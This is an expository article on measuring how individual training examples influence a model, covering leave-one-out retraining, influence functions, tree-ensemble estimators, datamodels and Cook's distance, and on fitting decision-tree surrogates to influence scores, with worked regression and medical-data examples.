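# Explaining which training examples influence a model by their features

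## How the influence of a training example is measured

A learning algorithm produces a model from a set of training examples. In supervised learning, each example consists of features, such as the measurements in one row of a table, and a label, the answer the model should learn to give for that row. Removing one example and running the algorithm again usually changes the model negligibly. When the change is larger, statisticians call the example influential. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), they began to study such examples in the 1970s because a single outlier can shift a least-squares line arbitrarily far. Today people mostly look for influential examples to find wrong labels or to identify the training data that led to a bad prediction.

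*Influential Instances*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, starts with a very simple case, a mean income. Suppose nine people earn 30,000 a year and a tenth earns 300,000, so the mean is 57,000. Removing the tenth person lowers the mean to 30,000, whereas removing any of the others only raises it to 60,000. The tenth person has a large influence on the mean but none on the median, which is 30,000 either way, so influence depends on the fitting method as well as the example.

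The chapter then moves to a real model, a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. Removing each of the 222 training penguins in turn and retraining gives every penguin a score, which is the average change in predicted probability. The highest score is 1.2 percentage points. The ranking is a good order in which to check records for errors. But a list of the ten most influential rows isn't much use as a description of the model, and it would be no use with dozens of columns instead of a few. A reader wants to know what distinguishes the influential rows from the rest.

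Once every training example has an influence score, one can fit an influence surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that predicts the score from the example's features. The surrogate's description of which examples are influential can only be as meaningful as the scores it is fitted to.

### Leave-one-out influence

Write $\hat y_k$ for the model's prediction on case $k$, and $\hat y_k^{(-i)}$ for the prediction after retraining without training example $i$. The leave-one-out influence of example $i$ on that one prediction is

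$$I_{i,k} = \left|\hat y_k - \hat y_k^{(-i)}\right|,$$

and averaging over all $n$ cases in the dataset gives its influence on the predictions as a whole:

$$I_i = \frac{I_{i,1} + I_{i,2} + \dots + I_{i,n}}{n}.$$

This method works for any model that can be retrained, but it is slow because it retrains the model once per example. With 1,000 examples and a model that takes a day to train, computing all the scores takes almost three years.

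Randomness in training also makes influence hard to measure. Neural networks start from random parameters and read the data in random order, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared this noise with the effect of changing the training subset. The variance of the noise was about 3.4 times that of the effect for a small image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times for two language models. Removing one example should have a far smaller effect than swapping one large random subset for another, so retraining once per example can easily measure little except the effect of the random seed. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise but takes several times as much compute.

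### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied an older statistical technique to machine learning to measure a training example's influence without retraining the model. The technique calculates how the model's optimal parameters would move if the example's weight were changed slightly, rather than if the example were deleted.

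Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ under parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At the new optimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

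Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Hence

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

That is the influence function for the parameters. For the loss on a test case, the chain rule multiplies it by the gradient of that loss. Each example has weight $\frac1n$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon=-\frac1n$, and the estimated change in test loss after removal is

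$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The estimate tends to be large when the training example and the test case both have large gradients, and when those gradients line up in a direction where moving the parameters raises the loss on the remaining training data only slightly. It also takes comparatively little computation. Koh and Liang approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once per test case without forming $H^{-1}$ itself, which would be impossible for a large network. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

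The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that $H$ has an inverse. It also extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight to its full removal. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients satisfies the assumptions about training and the loss, and Koh and Liang found that its estimates closely matched retraining on handwritten digits. Neural networks violate these assumptions, but when Koh and Liang added a damping term (a small constant on the diagonal of $H$) for a network that had not converged, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with retraining over the 100 most influential examples. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and the approximation is often much worse in larger ones.

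### What a score refers to

Two people can correctly compute influence on the same model and data and get quite different rankings of the training examples, because the term "influence" leaves several things unspecified.

The influence target is the quantity whose change is measured. It may be one prediction, all predictions, a single parameter, the loss on a validation set, or a fairness score. *Influential Instances* also suggests using the feature a decision tree picks for its first split. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes influence on the parameters from influence on the loss over an evaluation set, and points out that several popular estimators measure only influence on the loss. The two can differ. If two features are nearly copies of each other, an example can raise one coefficient and lower the other by the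 same amount, which changes the parameters but leaves almost every prediction the same.

The sign of an influence score shows whether a training example helps or hurts the model on a test case. An example is called a proponent if removing it raises the loss on the test case, and an opponent if removing it lowers the loss. Papers differ on which of the two scores positive. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, subtract the original loss from the retrained loss, so proponents score positive. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, subtract in the opposite order. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's confidence in its own prediction. A positive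 score there means that removing the example would lower that confidence, so an example can score highly for supporting a wrong prediction.

Taking absolute values removes the sign problem but also discards information. The amount lost depends on the case. In one experiment, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission. Only three of the 24 children under ten in the data had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the others, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential example. Absolute values would hide that the one child who had not been readmitted pushed the model towards the right answer, while the other three pushed it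 away.

With absolute scores, a surrogate could isolate these four patients with a single condition, "is a child". If the scores were signed, that condition would group a strong proponent with three strong opponents, so the surrogate would also need the label to separate them. I don't think either choice is wrong in general. Absolute scores are suited to finding which data matter at all, and signed scores to finding which data help.

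A training example's measured influence also depends on how many test cases it is averaged over. If an example raises one predicted probability by 0.02 and lowers another by 0.02, its average signed influence is zero, but its average absolute influence is 0.02. Signed scores averaged over a whole validation set can therefore hide an example that greatly improves predictions in one region of the input space and greatly worsens them in another.

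### Tree ensembles

The influence function does not apply to random forests and boosted trees, which are among the most common models for tabular data. This is because trees are built from splits such as "age below 40", and there is no gradient with respect to a split. Retraining still works and is the obvious choice for a few hundred rows.

For larger datasets Sharchilev and colleagues found a way around the problem for boosted trees, where the algorithm adds trees one after another and each new tree corrects the errors of the ensemble so far. Fitting such a tree has two stages: choose the splits, then compute a value for each leaf. In a common version the leaf value is

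$$-\eta\,\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the training examples in the leaf, $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of each example's loss with respect to its current prediction, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ a regularisation constant. When an example disappears, the splits either stay as they are or jump, while the leaf values shift smoothly. So Sharchilev and colleagues hold the splits fixed. Their method LeafRefit deletes the example from its leaves and recomputes the leaf values tree by tree. LeafInfluence differentiates the leaf values with respect to the example's weight, in the spirit of Koh and Liang.

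Sharchilev and colleagues tested how safe it is to hold the splits fixed. On a standard income dataset, they separated the training examples whose removal changed the splits from those whose removal did not. LeafRefit reproduced the ranking from real retraining perfectly for examples that left the splits unchanged, scoring 1.00 on a measure of ranking quality, but it scored 0.10 for examples that changed them. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both groups, but its ranking was compared with the derivative itself. Because an infinitesimal change of weight cannot move the splits, that result is no evidence that LeafInfluence agrees with retraining.

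Brophy and colleagues later compared eight methods on 22 datasets. Their own method, BoostIn, adds up an example's effect over the boosting steps with the splits held fixed. It matched or outperformed LeafInfluence and ran more than 10,000 times faster. Leave-one-out scores correlated very weakly with those of every other method, apparently because removing even one example often alters the trees slightly. For boosted trees, then, influence measured by retraining and influence measured with fixed splits are nearly separate quantities, and a surrogate fitted to one may not describe the other.

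### Prediction surrogates, datamodels and influence surrogates

The word "surrogate" has an older and more common use. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to run a complex model $g$ on the data $X$ and then fit a simple decision tree $h$ to the outputs, so that $h(X)\approx g(X)$. The tree is a rough flow chart of how $g$ turns features into predictions. LIME, a well-known variant, fits a simple model only in the neighbourhood of one case. Hall insists on reporting how well the simple model fits, because the fit can vary widely. On simulated data with four relevant features, three LIME models explained 72, 57 and 40 percent of the local variation, and the one with the poorest fit gave its largest contribution to a feature that was pure noise.

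A prediction surrogate treats the trained model as finished. Nothing in it refers to what would happen with other training data.

A datamodel does refer to that. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fix one test case, train many models on random subsets of the training data, and record each model's output on that case. They then fit a linear function

$$g(\mathbf 1_S) = \theta^\top \mathbf 1_S + \theta_0,$$

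where $\mathbf 1_S$ has one entry per training example, 1 if the example was in the subset $S$ and 0 if not. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The output was the margin by which the network preferred the correct class. On new random subsets the linear predictions correlated with the true average outputs at above 0.99, which is remarkable given how complicated the training of a network is.

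Each weight in $\theta$ estimates one example's influence on one test case. This estimate differs slightly from leave-one-out influence because it reflects the effect of adding the example to random half-sized datasets, rather than removing it from the full one. Ilyas and colleagues call the datamodel a surrogate, which can be confusing because its inputs deliberately leave out what the images contain. Each test case has a list of 50,000 weights, many of them zero, and someone still has to work out what the heavily weighted images have in common.

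An influence surrogate predicts such weights, or leave-one-out scores or influence-function estimates, from the features of the training examples.

| Model | One row of the data used to fit it | Inputs | Quantity predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction surrogate | One case shown to the trained model | The case's features | The trained model's prediction |
| Datamodel | One model trained on a random subset | A 0 or 1 for every training example | That model's output on a fixed test case |
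| Influence surrogate | One training example | The example's features, often with its label | The example's influence score |

A datamodel has no weight for an example that nobody has trained on yet. An influence surrogate can roughly estimate the new example's influence, provided that the features it uses capture what made the old examples influential. A prediction surrogate would only predict the label that the existing model would give the example.

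### Estimators in current use

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly measure influence in neural networks in one of four ways: they approximate the Hessian, project the gradients into fewer dimensions, follow the training trajectory, or retrain on random subsets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists these four approaches for language models. Vary and colleagues ran their tests on EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian; TRAK, which projects gradients; and SOURCE and TracIn, which follow the trajectory. Tan and colleagues add Diff-In, which sums second-order estimates over the training steps and does not need a convex loss. Libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) package such methods for large language models.

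TRAK produces something like a datamodel with less computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that TRAK replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the resulting scores over a small number of trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that these shortcuts introduce large errors, though TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from those with little influence.

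Researchers usually test these estimators with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain models on random subsets of the training data, use the influence scores to predict those models' outputs, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

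## Linear and logistic regression, where the causes of influence are known

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact effect of removing any training example, and each factor in the formula has a plain meaning. This makes it possible to check whether a surrogate fitted to linear-regression influence scores describes the causes of influence correctly. The check is harder for a random forest or a neural network, because nobody knows in advance what makes an example influential.

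### Leverage, residual and Cook's distance

Linear regression picks the coefficients $\hat\beta$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions. Write $x_i$ for the features of example $i$, with an extra entry of 1 for the intercept, and $X$ for the matrix that has these vectors as rows. The residual is $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, and the leverage is

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

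If the label of example $i$ goes up by 1, the prediction for that same example goes up by $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of coefficients. Labels play no part in it: the leverages would be the same for a regression of economic mobility or of Bigfoot sightings, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out. With a single feature the formula reduces to

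$$h_i = \frac1n + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

so leverage is lowest at the mean of $x$ and grows with the squared distance from it on either side.

Removing example $i$ and refitting changes the coefficients by

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta^{(-i)} = (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The division by $1-h_i$ is there because the example has already pulled the line towards itself, which makes its residual look smaller than it should. The quantity $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is its residual against the line that the other examples produce on their own. Multiplying the change in coefficients by $X$ gives the change in all $n$ predictions, and the squared length of that vector is $e_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)^2$. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, divided it by the number of coefficients $p$, counting the intercept, and by the estimated error variance $\hat\sigma^2$:

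$$D_i = \frac{\sum_k \left(\hat y_k-\hat y_k^{(-i)}\right)^2}{p\,\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}\cdot\frac{e_i^2}{p\,\hat\sigma^2}.$$

This is Cook's distance. It measures leave-one-out influence on all predictions, except that it sums squared changes instead of averaging absolute ones. The denominator is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking.

The same distance can have quite different causes. Cook imagined four examples with the same distance but with leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 standard errors, respectively. In a model with three coefficients and 27 examples, removing any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. Cook thought the two with the largest residuals could be outliers in the label, but that understanding the other two would require looking at their features. He advised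 printing the residual, a measure of leverage and the distance in three columns. A surrogate fitted to the distance uses only the last column.

### Six points

Take $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8$ and $y = 0, 1, 2, 6, 4, 8$. Every point lies on the line $y=x$ except the fourth, whose label is 6 instead of 3. The mean of $x$ is 3, and the squared distances from it sum to 40. Least squares gives $\hat y = 0.5 + x$. The squared residuals sum to 7.5, so $\hat\sigma^2 = 7.5/(6-2) = 1.875$, and with $p=2$ the denominator $p\hat\sigma^2$ is 3.75.

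| $x$ | $y$ | Prediction | Residual $e$ | Leverage $h$ | $h/(1-h)^2$ | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.392 | 1.058 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.267 | 0.496 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.192 | 0.293 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.192 | 0.293 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 0.792 | 18.240 | 1.216 |

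For example, the last point has $h = 1/6 + 25/40 = 0.792$ and $D = 0.25 \times 18.24 / 3.75 = 1.216$. Its residual is no larger than those of four other points, so its score comes from its position. The fourth point is at the mean of $x$, where leverage is lowest, and its influence comes only from its label.

Refitting confirms both explanations. Without the fourth point the line becomes $\hat y = x$, so every prediction falls by 0.5 and the slope stays the same. Without the last point it becomes $\hat y = 1.3x$, which gives 10.4 at $x=8$. The last point's label is 2.4 below that line but only 0.5 below the full fit.

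The most influential point is a good one. It lies on $y=x$ with the other four and stops the odd label at $x=3$ from tilting the line. Someone who took the highest score as a sign of an error would delete this point instead of the one at $x=3$.

The fourth point has no influence on the slope. Its influence on the prediction at $x=2$ is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the last point.

### What a surrogate finds in them

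A decision tree with one split, fitted to the six distances with $x$ as the only input, splits between 4 and 8, say at $x > 6$. It predicts 1.216 for the last point and 0.109, their average, for the other five. The tree explains about 90% of the variance in the scores it was fitted to, but its description, "examples with large $x$ are influential", is based on one point, even though it sounds like a general finding. Fidelity on held-out examples matters because a tree fitted to only the other five scores splits between 2 and 3 and predicts 0.21 for the example at $x=8$, instead of 1.216.

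Squaring also accounts for some of that 90%. If influence is measured by the average absolute change in prediction instead, the last point scores 0.63 and the fourth 0.50, so their scores are much closer. The best split is still at $x>6$, but it explains only 57% of the variance.

A straight line in $x$ describes leverage less well than a tree does. Fitted to the six leverages, the line slopes upwards because the far point lies on the right. It predicts the lowest leverage, 0.16, at $x=0$, where the true value, 0.39, is the second highest. If the $x$ values had been symmetric around their mean, the line would have been flat and explained none of the variation in leverage. Adding a squared term in $x$ reproduces leverage exactly, and a tree can approximate it with one cut on each side of the mean.

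None of this explains the fourth point's influence. A deeper tree could isolate the interval from 2.5 to 3.5 and fit better, but its rule would be false, because a new example at $x=3$ with the label 3.5 would fall in that interval, lie exactly on the fitted line and have no influence. The label alone doesn't explain the influence either, since 6 lies between two unremarkable labels, 4 and 8. A label of 6 is unusual for $x=3$, and the residual measures how unusual it is. A tree that splits on $x>6$ and then on whether the residual exceeds 1.5 in absolute value explains 99.8% of the variance, compared with 93% when the second split also has to use $x$.

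Even with the right inputs, the surrogate depends on how the scores were estimated. Applied to linear regression, the influence function gives the same change in coefficients as the exact formula but without the division by $1-h_i$. It therefore understates the change by only a sixth for the fourth point, but almost fivefold for the last. Computing Cook's distance from these estimates gives 0.278 for the fourth point and 0.053 for the last, which reverses the ranking. The split at $x>6$ would then explain less than 1% of the variance. So a surrogate fitted to influence-function scores can miss high-leverage examples even when it reproduces the scores well.

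### The logistic case

Logistic regression has no exact removal formula, but its influence function separates into factors that are just as easy to read. Code the label as 0 or 1, let $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-\hat\theta^\top x})$ be the predicted probability of a 1, and let $r = y-\hat p$ be the residual. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and its gradient with respect to the parameters is

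$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = -(y-\hat p)\,x = -r\,x.$$

Putting this into the general formula for the change in test loss after removal gives

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac1n\; r\; r_{\text{test}}\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x, \qquad H=\frac1n\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where any penalty on the coefficients adds its own term to $H$. Koh and Liang derive the same result with labels coded as −1 and 1.

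The training residual $r$ gives badly fitted examples more influence. If the model gives an example a probability of 0.99 and the label is 1, the residual is 0.01. If the label were 0 and the fit were otherwise the same, the residual would be −0.99, and the example would have 99 times the influence. The test residual $r_{\text{test}}$ works the same way for the test case. The remaining factor, $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$, measures the similarity between the two sets of features, with $H^{-1}$ weighting the directions as in the general formula.

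Because residuals are positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, the sign of the score depends on whether the two labels agree and whether the similarity is positive. Koh and Liang tested the score without some of its factors, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training residual, many well-fitted images appeared far more influential than they were. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful, because pixel values, and therefore their plain products, are never negative. Many harmful images actually had the same label as the test image. One was a 7 so different from the test 7, by the model's measure of similarity, that it made the model less confident about the test image. A surrogate whose only input was whether the labels matched would get such cases wrong.

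In logistic regression, leverage also depends on the fitted probability $\hat p$. Rodríguez gives this version in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, where each example has the weight $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The weight is 0.25 when $\hat p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $\hat p$ is 0.99, so an example far from the mean can still have little leverage if its fitted probability is close to 0 or 1. Labels affect leverage indirectly, through the fitted probabilities.

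In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981), Pregibon described logistic regression models as extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme feature values, and developed measures of influence for them. His approximation to Cook's distance removes an example, takes one step of the fitting algorithm, and restores the division by $1-h$. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up such steps to estimate the effect of removing a group, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) starts from Pregibon's formula before turning to neural networks.

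statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit* reworks one of Pregibon's own examples, with 39 observations, two features and a yes-or-no outcome. Two cases stand out, with distances of 0.43 and 0.33, while the next highest is 0.07. Their leverages, 0.087 and 0.095, are close to the average of 0.077, but their residuals are more than three standard errors. Another case has a leverage of 0.246 and a distance of only 0.055. A rule about the two features might locate the two influential cases, but it would not give the reason for their scores. The one-step method tends to understate large changes, so the true distances of these two cases may be higher still.

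### Which inputs a surrogate needs

In both kinds of regression, the surrogate needs the features, because leverage and similarity depend on them. It also needs either the label or the residual. The residual is usually better for a small tree, because a tree splits on one input at a time. Given only $x$ and $y$, the tree would have to approximate a condition such as "$y-x$ is above 2" with a series of splits on $x$ and $y$ separately.

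The surrogate also needs interactions, meaning that the effect of one input may depend on another, because Cook's distance multiplies a residual term by a leverage term. In Cook's analysis of American employment from 1947 to 1962, 1951 had the highest distance but neither the largest residual nor the highest leverage, so checking only the extremes of each would have missed it. A surrogate that adds up separate contributions can handle the product if it predicts the logarithm of Cook's distance, because logarithms turn products into sums. This does not work for signed scores, because they can be negative.

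Leverage itself can depend on a combination of features. *Influential observations*, a textbook section on regression, gives the example of a very tall woman in a model that uses height and sex. Her height might not be unusual in the data as a whole, and neither is her sex, but the combination is rare. A surrogate that treats the two features separately would not identify her as a high-leverage point.

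Using the residual can show that examples are influential because the model fits them badly, but not why it fits them badly. Features the model never used can sometimes explain why. A regression in the Carnegie Mellon University lecture predicts economic mobility in American communities from the share of workers with short commutes. Of the ten communities with the highest Cook's distances, seven are in the Dakotas and three in Alaska. All seven Dakotan communities are also among the ten with the largest residuals, but two of the Alaskan ones, Kotzebue and Bethel, are not. Those two have high leverage because their shares of short commutes are very high, at 86 and 91 percent. A surrogate with the commute share as its only input could find the Alaskan communities. It would also need the state, which the regression did not include, to identify the Dakotan ones.

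### Surrogates for a single prediction

When the influence target is a single prediction, $r_{\text{test}}$ and the vector $v = H^{-1}x_{\text{test}}$ are the same for every training example, so each example's score is proportional to $r\,(v^\top x)$. The scores therefore differ only because of the examples' residuals and how far their features point in the direction $v$. *Influential Instances* accordingly interprets the influence formula as a measure of similarity as the model has learned it.

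The six points show how much this affects a surrogate. In linear regression, the similarity between examples $i$ and $k$ is $x_k^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$. For the prediction at $x=8$, it is highest for the last point, at 0.79, and falls steadily to −0.21 for the point at $x=0$. For the prediction at $x=0$, the order is reversed, from 0.39 for the first point to −0.21 for the last. If the residuals were all the same size, a tree for the first prediction would pick out large $x$ and a tree for the second would mostly pick out small $x$, even though the model is the same and only the test point differs.

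The sum of an example's squared similarities to every training example, including itself, equals its leverage, $h_i$. A surrogate for all predictions can therefore show which examples occupy unusual positions in the data. When a surrogate covers only one prediction, it mostly describes examples that resemble the case in question, and a reader could have guessed much of that description from the case's own features.

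## Fitting a decision tree to influence scores

For most models, no formula splits an influence score into leverage, residual and similarity, so we have to find patterns in the scores by fitting a surrogate model. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Influential Instances* describes a simple way to do this, using the penguin data. An earlier edition used medical data and included the R code, which shows exactly how each step works.

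The medical data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. They cover 858 patients of a Venezuelan clinic, aged 13 to 84 (Shpaner, 2022, *Predicting Cervical Cancer From Biopsy Results*). The features include age, years of smoking, number of pregnancies, contraception and sexually transmitted diseases. Molnar trained a support vector machine to predict whether a woman's biopsy would show cervical cancer. This type of classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

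### The procedure

Suppose the training table has $n$ rows.

1. Train the model on all $n$ rows and record its prediction for each.
2. Remove row $i$, retrain, and predict all $n$ rows again. Write the differences $M_{k,i} = \hat y_k - \hat y_k^{(-i)}$ into column $i$ of a square matrix $M$. Repeat for every $i$.
3. Reduce $M$ to one score per training example. For influence on the predictions as a whole, average the absolute values in column $i$. For influence on the prediction for one case $k$, take the absolute value of the single entry $M_{k,i}$.
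4. Add the scores to the training table as a new column, each next to the row it belongs to.
5. Fit a small regression tree that predicts the new column from the others, and read off the conditions that lead to the highest scores.

To find its first split, the tree-fitting algorithm goes through every feature and every cut-off. Each candidate, such as "age below 35", divides the rows into two groups, $A$ and $B$, with mean scores $\bar I_A$ and $\bar I_B$. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the smallest value of

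$$\sum_{i\in A}(I_i-\bar I_A)^2+\sum_{i\in B}(I_i-\bar I_B)^2,$$

then splits each group in the same way. Molnar stops after two levels, which gives at most four final groups, or leaves. He draws a box plot of the scores in each leaf instead of printing only the mean. This is useful because two leaves can have different means even though their scores overlap almost completely, and in that case the rule is a poor guide to any particular row.

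The earlier code also leaves the diagonal of $M$ blank, so an example's score excludes its effect on its own prediction. The formula in the chapter includes that effect, which can change the ranking. Among the six points used earlier for linear regression, the point at $x=8$ has an average absolute influence of 0.63 and the mislabelled point at $x=3$ has 0.50. Without the effects on their own predictions, the scores are 0.38 and 0.50, and the mislabelled point ranks first.

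Molnar says he misuses the tree to find structure in the scores, not to make predictions. Neither edition reports how much of the variation in the scores its trees explain. How well a tree fits the scores still matters, because a tree that fits them badly has not found much structure in them.

### Choosing the inputs

The earlier code gives the tree every column of the training table, including the biopsy result. By Shpaner's count, only 55 of the 858 women had a positive biopsy. If a logistic regression gave every woman the average risk of 6.4%, the residual would be 0.94 for a positive case and −0.06 for a healthy one. A positive case would then have about 15 times the influence of a healthy woman with the same features. A support vector machine works differently, but the rare positive cases would probably still stand out. Without the biopsy result, a tree would attribute their influence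 to whatever features they happen to share.

However, a tree with two levels has at most three splits, and if the label is included, one of them may show only that positive cases matter, which most readers would have guessed. Fitting separate trees to the positive and healthy cases would instead show which cases matter within each class, although 55 rows are enough for only a very small tree.

The residual is another possible input, and the retraining in step 2 provides an especially good version of it. The model retrained without row $i$ predicts $\hat y_i - M_{i,i}$ for that row. Subtracting this prediction from the label gives a residual that training on the row has not reduced. In linear regression, it equals $e_i/(1-h_i)$. The ordinary residual is much less useful for a random forest, because a forest usually fits its training rows very closely. The earlier code blanks the diagonal,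 which discards the $M_{i,i}$ values needed for this calculation.

Missing values can also make a split misleading. *Risk Factors for Cervical Cancer (Classification)*, the earlier edition's description of the data, says that Molnar replaced each missing value with the most frequent value in its column. He called this probably a bad solution, since women may leave private questions blank for reasons related to the answer. The time since a woman's first diagnosis of a sexually transmitted disease is missing in 787 of the 858 rows. A split on that column would at best separate some of the 71 women with a recorded value from everyone else, but it would look like a finding about time. Adding a column that marks missing values would let the tree split directly on whether a value was recorded.

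### Choosing the surrogate

Molnar notes that any interpretable model could replace the tree. A sparse linear model, which gives most features a coefficient of zero, is easy to read but misses the rise in leverage on both sides of the mean. An additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds them up, captures that rise but not interactions. A tree can represent both the rise and interactions, but in abrupt steps.

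Two levels are often too few, because a tree that has made one cut on each side of the mean needs a third level to split the outer groups by residual. A much deeper tree may end up describing individual rows. With 222 penguins, the average leaf has about 56 birds in a tree with two levels and about seven in a full tree with five. Influence scores also tend to include a few very large values, and squared errors give those values a lot of weight.

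Correlated features make the choice of split partly arbitrary. According to *Data and Models*, the chapter that introduces the penguin data, body mass and flipper length have a correlation of 0.87. If larger penguins were more influential, a tree could split on either measurement with almost the same result, and a small change in the scores could change which one it uses. A split on body mass is therefore not evidence that flipper length is irrelevant. Refitting the tree to random resamples of the rows would show how often the split changes.

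### Global trees and single-case trees

$M$ contains the effect of removing each training example on every prediction, so one round of retraining is enough to fit both a global tree, which covers all predictions, and a separate tree for each prediction. Molnar fits both kinds of tree to absolute values, so a patient's tree cannot show which training examples raise her predicted risk and which lower it.

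In the earlier edition, the global tree splits at age 35, and women aged 35 and over have the most influence on the support vector machine. They make up less than a quarter of the data, since Shpaner reports an upper quartile of 32 for age.

Molnar then fitted a tree for the woman with the highest predicted probability of cancer. It splits at 18.5 years of smoking, and the training cases above that value had the most influence on her prediction. The most influential was a 28-year-old woman recorded as having smoked for 22 years, which would mean she started at six. Molnar thought this was probably a data error. It can't be a value he filled in himself, because he would have used the most frequent value, which is zero since only about one woman in seven in the data smokes.

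This is a good result for influence analysis, but only part of it is due to the tree. Molnar found the record by looking for the highest score, which a sorted list would also have shown. The tree gave a reason to look at the smoking column. However, the record is suspicious because of its combination of age and years of smoking, which the 18.5-year rule doesn't capture.

The earlier edition also includes how long the patient herself had smoked, so readers can check whether the tree mostly describes women like her.

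Both editions recommend checking influential records first. A good reason to do so is that an existing error often makes a record influential, as the wrong label does at $x=3$. The editions give a weaker reason, that an error in an influential record would strongly affect the predictions. But the records with the largest effect when removed don't necessarily have the largest effect when one of their values changes. In the six-point regression, removing the point at $x=3$ changes the other predictions by 0.5 on average, five times as much as removing the point at $x=2$. Yet adding 1 to either label changes the six predictions by the same average amount, 0.17.

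### Influential examples and sensitive predictions

The age tree describes women whose removal from the training data changes the model's predictions, and those predictions may be for anyone. So the tree doesn't support the earlier edition's conclusion that the model becomes increasingly unstable when it predicts cancer for older women. Such instability would mean that predictions for older women change a lot when other women are removed from the training data.

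Averaging the absolute values down a column of $M$ gives the influence of a training example, and averaging them along a row gives the sensitivity of a prediction. The six points show how different the two can be. As in Molnar's code, the averages below leave out each point's effect on its own prediction.

| $x$ | Influence of the example on the other predictions | Sensitivity of its prediction to removing other examples |
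|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The two most influential examples, at $x=3$ and $x=8$, have the two least sensitive predictions. The most sensitive prediction is at $x=4$, where the example is among the least influential. A reader who used a tree fitted to the influence column to look for unstable predictions would therefore find the most stable ones instead.

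The result depends partly on leaving the diagonal blank. When the averages include each point's effect on its own prediction, $x=8$ has the highest value in both columns, at 0.63 and 0.47. Removing that point changes the prediction there by 1.9, and this number enters both averages.

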